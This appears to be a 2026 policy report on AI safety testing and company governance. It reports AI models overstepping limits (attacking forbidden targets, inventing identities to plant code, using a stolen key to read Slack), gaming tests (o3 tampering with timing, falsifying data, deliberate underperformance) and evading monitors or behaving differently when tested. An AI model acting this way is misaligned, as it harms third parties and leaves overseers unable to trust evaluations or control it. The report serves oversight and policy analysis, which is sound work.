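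Attackers can try again when they fail, so a success rate for single attempts means little. The testing company Gray Swan measured how often hidden instructions, known as prompt injections, could misdirect an agent. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Astra in about 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27% for its predecessor. A year earlier, attackers had succeeded about half the time within ten attempts, according to a November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The decline is encouraging, though the tests may not be comparable.

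Bengio and colleagues call the usual answer to imperfect safeguards "defence-in-depth", which means using several layers so that one can stop what another misses. If refusals stop 90% of attacks and a separate filter stops 90% of the rest, only 1% get through. This works only if the layers fail for different reasons. If the same disguise fools both, the filter adds nothing. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its filters to make shared failures less likely.

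### What outside testers get to see

Government institutes and private evaluators usually test a model in the last weeks before its release. In 2025 OpenAI gave early versions of its o3 model to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and to its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). METR worked on o3 and a smaller model for 15 days and found that o3 sometimes cheated. In 5 of 24 attempts at a task to make a program run faster, o3 tampered with the timing. OpenAI accepted in its summary of the work that outsiders who see only a finished model can give only limited assurances, and that stronger ones might require testing during development.

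Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, had access to a nearly final version of Astra for three days and could read its chain of thought for two of them. Apollo was never able to read GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it compared Astra's reasoning with that of an older model, GPT-5.5. AISI ran out of time to test whether Astra could evade monitoring while working as an agent. During long simulated hacking tasks, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning that AISI should have received were missing. Outside testers can find faults under these conditions, but they can't search thoroughly enough for a clean report to be much evidence that a model is safe.

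### Internal review, the system card and staged access

Before the launch, OpenAI's staff compiled the evidence about safeguards in an internal report. After the usual recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders decided the safeguards were sufficient. Outsiders can read only a summary, because the full report contains details that would help attackers.

OpenAI published Astra's system card on the day of release, so most customers had no chance to study it first. The company then revised it several times. On 9 September it added a clearer warning that a model with no failures in a test may still fail elsewhere. On 22 September it corrected the scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly. A hospital that downloaded the card on launch day would have had the wrong scores and a less clear warning, so a business that relies on a system card should check for revisions.

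Staged access lets a developer release a model without giving everyone all its abilities. OpenAI reserved Astra's most advanced hacking skills for a small group of testers and planned to extend some of those skills to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for code that demonstrates an attack. With Daybreak Blue access, it completed 92%, because defenders need such code to check whether a flaw is serious. Ordinary users and vetted defenders use the same model, but the risk depends on how well OpenAI checks who is asking. This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety isn't a property of the model alone.

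### What it means to see no failures

Suppose a developer runs 300 independent trials of a new model and sees no dangerous behaviour. If the model failed 1% of the time, it would have a 99% chance of passing each trial and about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. But at a rate of 1%, a model used a million times would fail about 10,000 times.

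When a model completes every trial without a failure, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on its failure rate. After 3,000 such trials, the limit is about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. To show that failures happen less than once in a million uses, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure. That many trials is feasible for short questions that a computer can mark, but not for tasks that take an agent 29 hours.

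The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. If the 300 trials consist of ten situations repeated 30 times, and the model always behaves the same way in the same situation, the developer has in effect run only ten trials, and the limit rises from 1% to about 26%. Difficult tests can also overstate how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI, for example, picks many of its test cases because earlier models handled them badly.

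A test may show little about a model's safety even if the model never misbehaves in it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and planted an easier target that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI warned that Astra's result was limited evidence because the test used only two kinds of planted target.

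AISI then placed Astra in simulated hacking tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked targets outside its task, for instance by inventing false identities to slip harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. The Next Web reported that in results AISI published on 28 September, Astra completed such attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had been the safer model in OpenAI's test, so a company that had run only one of the two tests would have drawn the wrong general conclusion.

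### Models that recognise tests

Tests are also less informative if a model behaves differently when it thinks somebody is testing it. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that this had become more common and that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release as a result. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being in a test in 41% of samples, and in 51% when it had the most time to think. For GPT-5.5 the figure was 28%. Astra behaved well in most of Apollo's tests. In one test, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra so often recognised the tests and the testing period was short.

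OpenAI tried to make a test that looked like ordinary work. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra continue from there while another model imitated the software's responses. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations as serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, Astra extracted a secret key and used it to read Slack messages without permission. When OpenAI showed a judging model the real and imitated versions side by side, the judging model picked the imitation as the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the imitation were perfect.

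Even so, Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. OpenAI removed every task in which either model had expressed this suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor. This is a good check, but it can only remove tasks where a model wrote its suspicion down. Astra writes shorter notes than GPT-5.6 Sol and has more control over them. When told to write its notes in a set style, such as alternating capitals, it did so in 61% of medium-length cases, up from 16%.

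Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's simulations, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. It may have attacked because it believed nobody would be hurt, in which case AISI's figures exaggerate the danger. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card. Even a model that attacks only when it believes nobody will be hurt could harm real people by mistake. AISI pointed out that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated before they acted outside their task.

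### After release

The tests cover a model in the products and settings that existed at the time. On 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added a section to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Such an agent has many more chances to make a rare mistake than a chatbot that answers and stops. Customers also connect the model to their own tools, and attackers keep looking for new jailbreaks.

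OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring. When Astra uses tools for a customer, an automated system reads its chain of thought and actions, and can pause or end the conversation if something looks seriously wrong. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. The monitor runs while the agent is working, so harm can happen before the monitor reacts. It also can't automatically pause some requests made through OpenAI's developer interface, because it can't identify which requests belong to the same conversation. A company building an agent on Astra may want to ask whether automatic pausing works with its type of connection.

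Monitoring works best against obvious misbehaviour. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the planted target in the hacking test, a monitor with access to its notes and actions caught every successful attack. A monitor with access only to the notes caught fewer once Astra knew about it, and Astra carried out some successful attacks without writing notes. In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage the company's own systems, and it sometimes avoided setting off the most urgent kind of alert. Monitors almost entirely missed deliberate underperformance on the test of dangerous knowledge. Monitoring therefore covers some of the risk that testing leaves, but it is least effective where testing is also weak.

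### The case for testing, and what would settle the dispute

Testing can rule out some risks, especially when a model falls far short of the ability needed to cause harm. In 2025 o3 solved none of the four hard hacking challenges set by the security company Pattern Labs, which concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Better instructions might have improved its results a little, but were unlikely to make it as capable as Astra. Tests can also rule out particular ways of hiding reasoning. OpenAI asked Astra to solve difficult mathematics problems secretly while writing software, and a monitor with full access detected this every time. This suggests that Astra can't yet hide long reasoning inside unrelated work.

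This defence weakens as models improve, because their test results get closer to dangerous levels. Testers could once underestimate a model's abilities and still be right that it was below a danger threshold, but now a modest error may make that conclusion wrong. Adding safeguards whenever a developer can't rule out a danger is a reasonable response, provided the safeguards work.

Much of the disagreement is about how far to trust a test that finds few problems, and developers could measure how accurate such tests are. OpenAI's replayed coding tasks predict about six serious flags per 10,000 tasks when Astra is used inside the company. If OpenAI published the rate its monitors found in real work, counted in the same way, outsiders could check the prediction. A real rate of 60 per 10,000, for example, would be ten times the prediction.

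Developers could also test outside evaluators by training several models, giving some of them a hidden dangerous ability or a habit of cheating, and asking the evaluators to find out which ones, under the same deadlines and restrictions as in a real release. If evaluators with three days found nine in ten of the planted faults, a clean report on the next model would deserve considerable trust. If they found two in ten, companies would need to give them more time and access, or stop presenting their reports as reassurance. For biological weapons, repeating the trial by Hong and colleagues with current models and several hundred more people would show whether the models' high exam scores have begun to translate into success in the laboratory.

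## Whether companies keep their own safety rules under competition

A safety test only protects people if the developer acts on the result. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer's framework may call for more safeguards or a delay, possibly just as a competitor launches a similar model. Developers wrote these frameworks themselves and can rewrite them, so people disagree about how much the frameworks matter.

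Optimists think a published rule binds a company even if nobody can enforce it, because breaking it would embarrass the company, and might lead some engineers to resign and business customers to choose a supplier they trust more. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early defence, argued that such policies create urgency around safeguards and make a pause more likely if the safeguards aren't ready in time. It did not present them as a substitute for regulation. Pessimists expect companies to keep their rules only until a rival goes ahead without similar limits.

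### Why it is hard to wait alone

An invented example illustrates the pessimists' concern. Two equal companies each have a new model that needs three more months of safety work. Each can wait or release now. The table scores how good each outcome is for each company, with company A's score first.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by releasing and only 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by waiting. Releasing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this situation, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma, both release and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both waited.

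Now suppose a company loses 2 points for releasing early, because customers leave, engineers resign or a regulator fines it. A company that releases alone gets 2 points instead of 4, and if both release, each gets 0. Waiting is now better whatever the other company does, and any penalty above 1 point would have the same effect. The optimists expect reputation to work this way.

However, the penalty has to apply to both companies. If only A has made a public promise, only A is penalized for releasing early. A then waits and scores 1, while B releases and scores 4. Compared with both releasing, A's promise lowers its own score by one point and raises B's by two.

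The example also assumes that the companies are equal, that they decide only once, and that everyone can see what they do. Real developers release models every few months. If B responded to an early release by never waiting again, A would gain one point now and lose one at every later release, so a patient company might wait even without a penalty. It would have less reason to wait if it thought the next model would decide the race. Customers can see a launch date, but they can't easily see which tests a company skipped or how its staff use a model before launch, so they may not know when to punish it.

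The assumption that the companies are equal may be the least realistic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the industry in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He thinks some companies just behind the leaders would treat a leader's pause as an opportunity. Such a company might not want a joint pause either, since it would remain behind. If B scored only 1 when both waited, it would prefer both to release, and the penalty would have to exceed 3 points to make it wait.

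### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

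The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did best on content provenance (marking AI-made sound and images so that people can tell where they came from), with an average of 92%. They did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

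Companies that make no sound or images automatically got full marks for provenance, but the eight that do make them still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment. A zero on security means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company left its weights unprotected. The companies had not promised to publish their security measures, and too much detail would help thieves. But for each security question, at least one company gave public evidence, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

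Answers to individual questions are more useful for judging the effect of competition. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements for sharing private information with the government. These results are what one would expect if companies mainly keep the promises that require little sacrifice.

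Wang and colleagues could not tell what the companies would have done without the commitments, so their study doesn't prove that the commitments changed company behavior. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the others. Pressure from other members might explain the gap, but so might the larger budgets of companies such as Google and Microsoft. The researchers also did not examine what a company does when keeping a promise means letting a competitor launch first.

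### Who did what they promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check, because the companies promised to publish a safety framework and anyone can look for one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 20 companies, 12 of which had published frameworks by December 2025. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published nothing that METR counted: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai.

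Most of the companies kept their promise to publish a safety framework, though many did so fairly late. The number of developers with a framework more than doubled during 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. But publishing a framework doesn't delay a product, so keeping this promise is only weak evidence that a company would accept a delay.

METR's 2024 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the first three frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all set conditions for halting development and deployment. Two years later, reviewers concluded that all three companies had weakened their promises to halt.

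### The AI Safety Index and its critics

That conclusion comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies in July. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, such as outside testing and whistleblower protection, and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. Each expert graded only some of the areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades on the US university scale, where an A is worth 4.0.

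Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds.

The Future of Life Institute (2026) hopes that the Index's visible comparisons will create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". In terms of the example, it is trying to create the penalty for early release. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, says the survey already influences discussions inside companies, but he is not a neutral judge. Five of the nine companies answered the survey. xAI, which had answered in recent editions, did not, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Reputational pressure probably has the least effect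 on companies that don't mind a low grade.

Critics doubt that the panel is neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks, and that several panellists share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can add safety controls to suit their needs. Mistral's objection is reasonable when applied to comparing safety scores for the models alone, but it doesn't explain why the company has not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

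The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't verify companies' claims and that bad practice is hard to distinguish from poor disclosure. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades also don't certify that any model is safe in use. The finding about pauses is more reliable than the grades because it concerns published texts, which a sceptic can compare without trusting the panel.

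### Clauses about what competitors do

Even the early promises to pause had exceptions. In 2023 METR suggested that a careful developer could continue its work if other companies' work posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had tried every other way to prevent that risk. It would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

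Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The second version, from October 2024, had a much broader exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate the danger.

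One of the Index's reviewers said that OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors. The reviewer also said that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier commitments to pause.

There is a sensible argument for such clauses. If a rival's model will help anyone make a weapon, an attacker will use that model, so a second company's strict safeguards stop very few attacks while inconveniencing its honest customers. The company can say that relaxing them adds little risk.

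The argument depends on conditions that can change. If the rival later repairs its model, the company that relaxed its safeguards will have the weakest ones, and attackers will move to its model. A good clause would therefore specify when the company must restore its safeguards. The company also has to judge a competitor's safeguards from outside, and a harsh judgement would free it from an expensive rule. Two companies could each decide that the other was about to release something dangerous, and both could lower their standards before either had done so.

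### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone

In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever it could not keep the risk acceptably low, but kept its existing safeguards. One reason it gave was that if a careful company paused, less careful ones would set the pace. It also gave several reasons based on its experience with the old policy.

Anthropic found the thresholds less clear than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it didn't have strong evidence that the risk was high either. A pause would have been very costly and might not have persuaded anyone else to act. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in by this stage, but US politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It also doubted that one company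 could provide the strongest safeguards. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Karnofsky, writing from inside Anthropic, adds that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown that could do the company great damage. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of those thresholds. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Still, a weakness of strict rules is that they give a company a reason not to find a danger when finding it would badly harm the company, especially when the tests are ambiguous.

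The broken promise troubled many critics more than these arguments did. In replies to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, one reader recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had relied on the promise when choosing their careers. They argued that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave people the wrong impression, but points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy and that the exception for competitors was in the text.

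Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also complained that Anthropic had changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Anthropic's record of revisions partly supports this. On 14 May 2025, the company narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It began applying ASL-3 that same month. Anthropic called the change minor, and Karnofsky thinks that preventing theft by employees with authorised access to the weights would have been unrealistic in the time available. The timing still suggests that Anthropic relaxed the rule to meet its schedule, though there is no evidence that a particular competitor's launch was the cause.

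Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later warmed to it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause alone, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also noticed that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors did less, but now starts with weaker ones, which it strengthens if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

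In terms of the two-company example, Anthropic has removed a penalty that fell mainly on itself. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is similar, which could help if another company adopts better safeguards first. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will copy the weaker promises but not the new Risk Reports. Anthropic clarified in April that it is still free to pause, but this doesn't put pressure on any company to do so.

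### What explains the costs companies accepted in 2026

Companies did accept commercial setbacks in 2026. Besides the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model out of concern about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. These events don't fit the prediction that companies always put revenue first.

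Written rules explain only some of these decisions. The pauses at both companies followed incidents involving their own models, and Anthropic's came six months after it had dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI had reason to pause under its rule for Critical models and because of the incidents, and nobody outside the company can say which mattered more. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that internal standards affect releases, but the news came during the September pause, when a bad release would have been unusually embarrassing.

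Governments also forced some delays. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June, citing national security. Delays that governments order are not evidence that companies would have stopped on their own.

The Pentagon dispute is stronger evidence for the optimists. Anthropic kept to its limits even though xAI was offering the military AI "without ideological constraints". Anthropic may also have gained goodwill among staff and customers, which the optimists expect to keep safety rules alive. But the dispute was about who could use a model and for what, rather than when to release one. It also showed that such limits are hard to supervise. When journalists asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military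 had used the system. He maintained that the use had not crossed the company's red lines, because a person had made the final decision.

In the clearest case of a rule changing a company's conduct, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 because it could no longer show that its models posed little biological risk. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy, which gave many separate teams a shared goal that the company's leaders had publicly endorsed. He helped to design such policies, so he may overrate them, but he is specific about their effects and frank about their failures. His account suggests that rules can get a company to add safeguards while it keeps competing. It is much less certain that a rule could make a company stop while its rivals continue, and Karnofsky doubts that any leading company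 would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy.

Companies' recent calls for restraint are consistent with this. By July, both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow down or pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that neither offered to do so first. Both wanted several companies, in countries including the US and China, to stop together on terms that everyone could verify. In the example, this is an offer to wait if the other company also waits.

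### The record that would settle the matter

To find out whether companies keep their safety rules under competition, researchers would need a list of every time a framework required a safeguard or a delay. For each case, the list would give the date of the test result, what the company did and what it gave up. It would also show whether a rival was about to launch a similar model, and whether an incident or a government order had already forced the company to act.

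A single compliance rate would not show whether companies keep their safety rules under competition. In a hypothetical example, the rules applied in 40 cases. In 30 of them no rival was close, and companies followed the rules in 29. In the other ten a rival was about to launch, and companies followed the rules in two. The overall compliance rate would be 78%, but the rate under competition would be 20%.

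The list should also judge each decision by the rules that were in force a year earlier. Otherwise a company could loosen a requirement the week before its model reached the threshold and still have a perfect record.

The most convincing evidence would be a case in which a company held back a finished model because of its own rule while a rival sold something comparable, with no recent scandal or government order. None of the 2026 cases clearly fits. Companies hold much of the information needed to judge this, but they could publish it after each release without revealing anything useful to an attacker. For promises to governments, Wang and colleagues similarly recommend a public report after six months on what each company did and whether it would have done the same without the promise.

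## How boards, auditors, investors and laws check companies

Leading developers have weakened their own promises to halt, so a lot depends on whether anyone else can restrain them. To do that, a director, auditor, shareholder or regulator needs to know what is happening inside the company and have the power to act on it, but most have only one of these.

### OpenAI's two safety committees

Within OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group sees the most information, including test results and safeguard details that are too dangerous to publish. But it can only advise OpenAI's leaders, who are also responsible for revenue and launch dates.

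The Safety and Security Committee, made up of board members, oversees those leaders. It can demand information about their decisions, which the board can reverse. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Under the terms it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. On safety questions, the directors must consider only the company's mission.

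This is a strong power, but the committee can use it only if it hears about problems, and part-time directors mostly know what managers tell them. The committee can't act on employees' warnings, such as those about poor monitoring, if they reach only the executives. A power over releases would have done little about the July break-in at Hugging Face, since OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible.

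### Anthropic's trust and its limits

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the share prospectus the company filed on 26 October, describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body whose trustees have no financial stake in the business. Through a special class of share, the trust elects and removes the "Class T" directors, who make up a majority of the board.

The trust cannot withhold a model on its own. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, it can't directly dismiss the chief executive either. It would have to appoint directors willing to do so. That might work in a long disagreement about strategy, but it is too slow for a decision about next week's launch.

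The trust's majority also depends on filling its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, described the board in early October. The trust could choose four of the seven directors, but one of its seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Amodei, could break any tie, so he would have decided the vote if the board had split along those lines.

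The share offering gave Anthropic's seven co-founders more power. They now control a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. Outsiders can't fully check the trust's independence because its governing agreement is not public.

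Founder control at Anthropic could end. If fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins and their special share then disappears, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Because the trust controls most board seats, the Nasdaq stock exchange exempts Anthropic from some of its rules on independence. Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors.

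This structure protects the founders from investors who want faster growth. That helps safety as long as the founders judge the risks well, but it leaves few people able to overrule them if they don't.

### Internal auditors and whistleblowers

Internal auditors are employees who check whether other departments follow the company's rules. They should report to a board committee instead of to the managers whose work they examine. They can usually read records and interview staff. They can't stop a training run, but they can make sure the directors know about a problem.

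Auditors' work need not involve difficult science. To check whether staff followed OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alarms, an auditor could pick 60 past serious alarms at random and check the recorded times against the limit. If staff had broken the rule in 5% of all cases, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

Whistleblowers can reveal what auditors have missed or managers have hidden, but they take a personal risk. Former employees told a UK parliamentary committee that contracts and financial disincentives can discourage staff from raising concerns, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. For example, an employee whose savings are mostly in the company's shares could lose a lot by speaking up.

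California's frontier AI law, SB 53, forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send the person who made a report monthly updates on what they are doing about it. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers the same danger may have to rely on general employment law.

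### When shareholders can sue directors

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, where company directors have a legal duty of oversight that comes from the 1996 case *Caremark*. Directors can breach this duty by making no real attempt to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, or by knowingly ignoring warnings from the system they have. Shareholders sue over a breach on the company's behalf, so any damages normally go to the company.

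Such claims are hard to win because shareholders must show bad faith. A board that looked at the evidence and made a terrible decision has probably not broken the duty. Courts have taken a stricter view when the ignored risk was central to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a deadly outbreak of listeria. The board had no committee or regular process for food safety. In 2021 a judge allowed a similar suit against Boeing's board over the 737 MAX crashes, and the parties settled for $237.5 million.

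A court could well see model safety as equally central to a frontier developer. After the break-ins of 2026, directors would struggle to claim that nobody had warned them. The duty gives boards a good reason to form a safety committee, ask for regular reports and keep minutes. It gives them less reason to stop a dangerous project, because a board can meet the duty by listening carefully and then going ahead, and lawsuits come after the harm.

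### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the US public must tell buyers what could go wrong. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its filing to these risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which had listed in June, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them.

Anthropic says in its filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but its more specific warnings are probably more useful. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage on the company's reliance on its own models, which write a growing share of its code and do some of its safety research. A model that misbehaved during this work could undermine the research or introduce flaws into the next model. Anthropic also says that models have become better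 at hiding their aims, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* describes an earlier draft that called models' awareness of tests "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

Anthropic tells investors that it must judge when it has tested a model enough to release it. According to IT Masters Mag's Spanish-language report *IPO de Anthropic* (2026), the company can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. The company also warns that development could move too fast for adequate safety measures. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton School professor David Hsu called this "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences" rather than an ordinary technology risk.

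Anthropic also says in the filing that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. It may also be unable to insure narrower AI liabilities on reasonable terms. Insurance would normally pay part of a loss that exceeded a company's assets, but Anthropic is telling investors not to rely on that.

### What investors can do with the warnings

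Investors alarmed by the warnings can decline to buy the shares. Buyers can also sue if a prospectus contains a false statement or leaves out something important. But a detailed warning makes such a suit harder to win, because buyers can't easily claim they weren't told. The length of the list may therefore reflect the caution of Anthropic's lawyers as much as the danger of its products. Warnings protect a company less well if they present something that has already happened as only a possibility. Anthropic's models had already broken into real organisations by October, so the exact wording of its warnings matters.

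Investors have little power to change what Anthropic does. If every other voter opposed the founders on a general shareholder matter, the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Jarvis (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* that Anthropic's filing warns shareholders they may find it difficult to replace directors and managers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes another warning that the structure could lead to decisions that conflict with shareholders' financial interests.

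Delaware law also lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue to make directors balance profit against the public purpose, if together they own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price of $83, $2 million worth is about 24,100 Anthropic shares. People who own no shares can't bring this claim, even if the company's products have harmed them.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share sales, can delay an offering if the company's disclosures are inadequate. It does not judge whether the investment is good or the product is safe. It declared Anthropic's filing effective on 18 November, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Prices IPO at $83 Ahead of Nasdaq Debut* (2026). Anthropic had expected to charge $70 to $78 a share, but strong demand let it charge $83.

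Trading began the next day. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that the sale raised a record $81 billion. The shares opened more than 30% above the offering price, though the gains faded during the day. Some safety advocates published an open letter against the offering, and protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters and near the Nasdaq in New York.

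The warnings did not put off enough buyers to hurt the sale, but that is weak evidence about whether they are right. Someone who expected human extinction could not make money by betting on it, so a share price is a poor guide to that risk. Investors have a stronger reason to watch for smaller failures. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research said the more immediate question was whether misbehaving models would prevent the company from growing.

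### What critics say the filing omits

Critics disagree about which risks Anthropic neglected. Mowshowitz complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic counts harms only when they might cost its shareholders money. He is a dean at Tufts University and keeps a register of AI harms with the charity Oxfam. He says the filing mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. He wants a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", which would include details of who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

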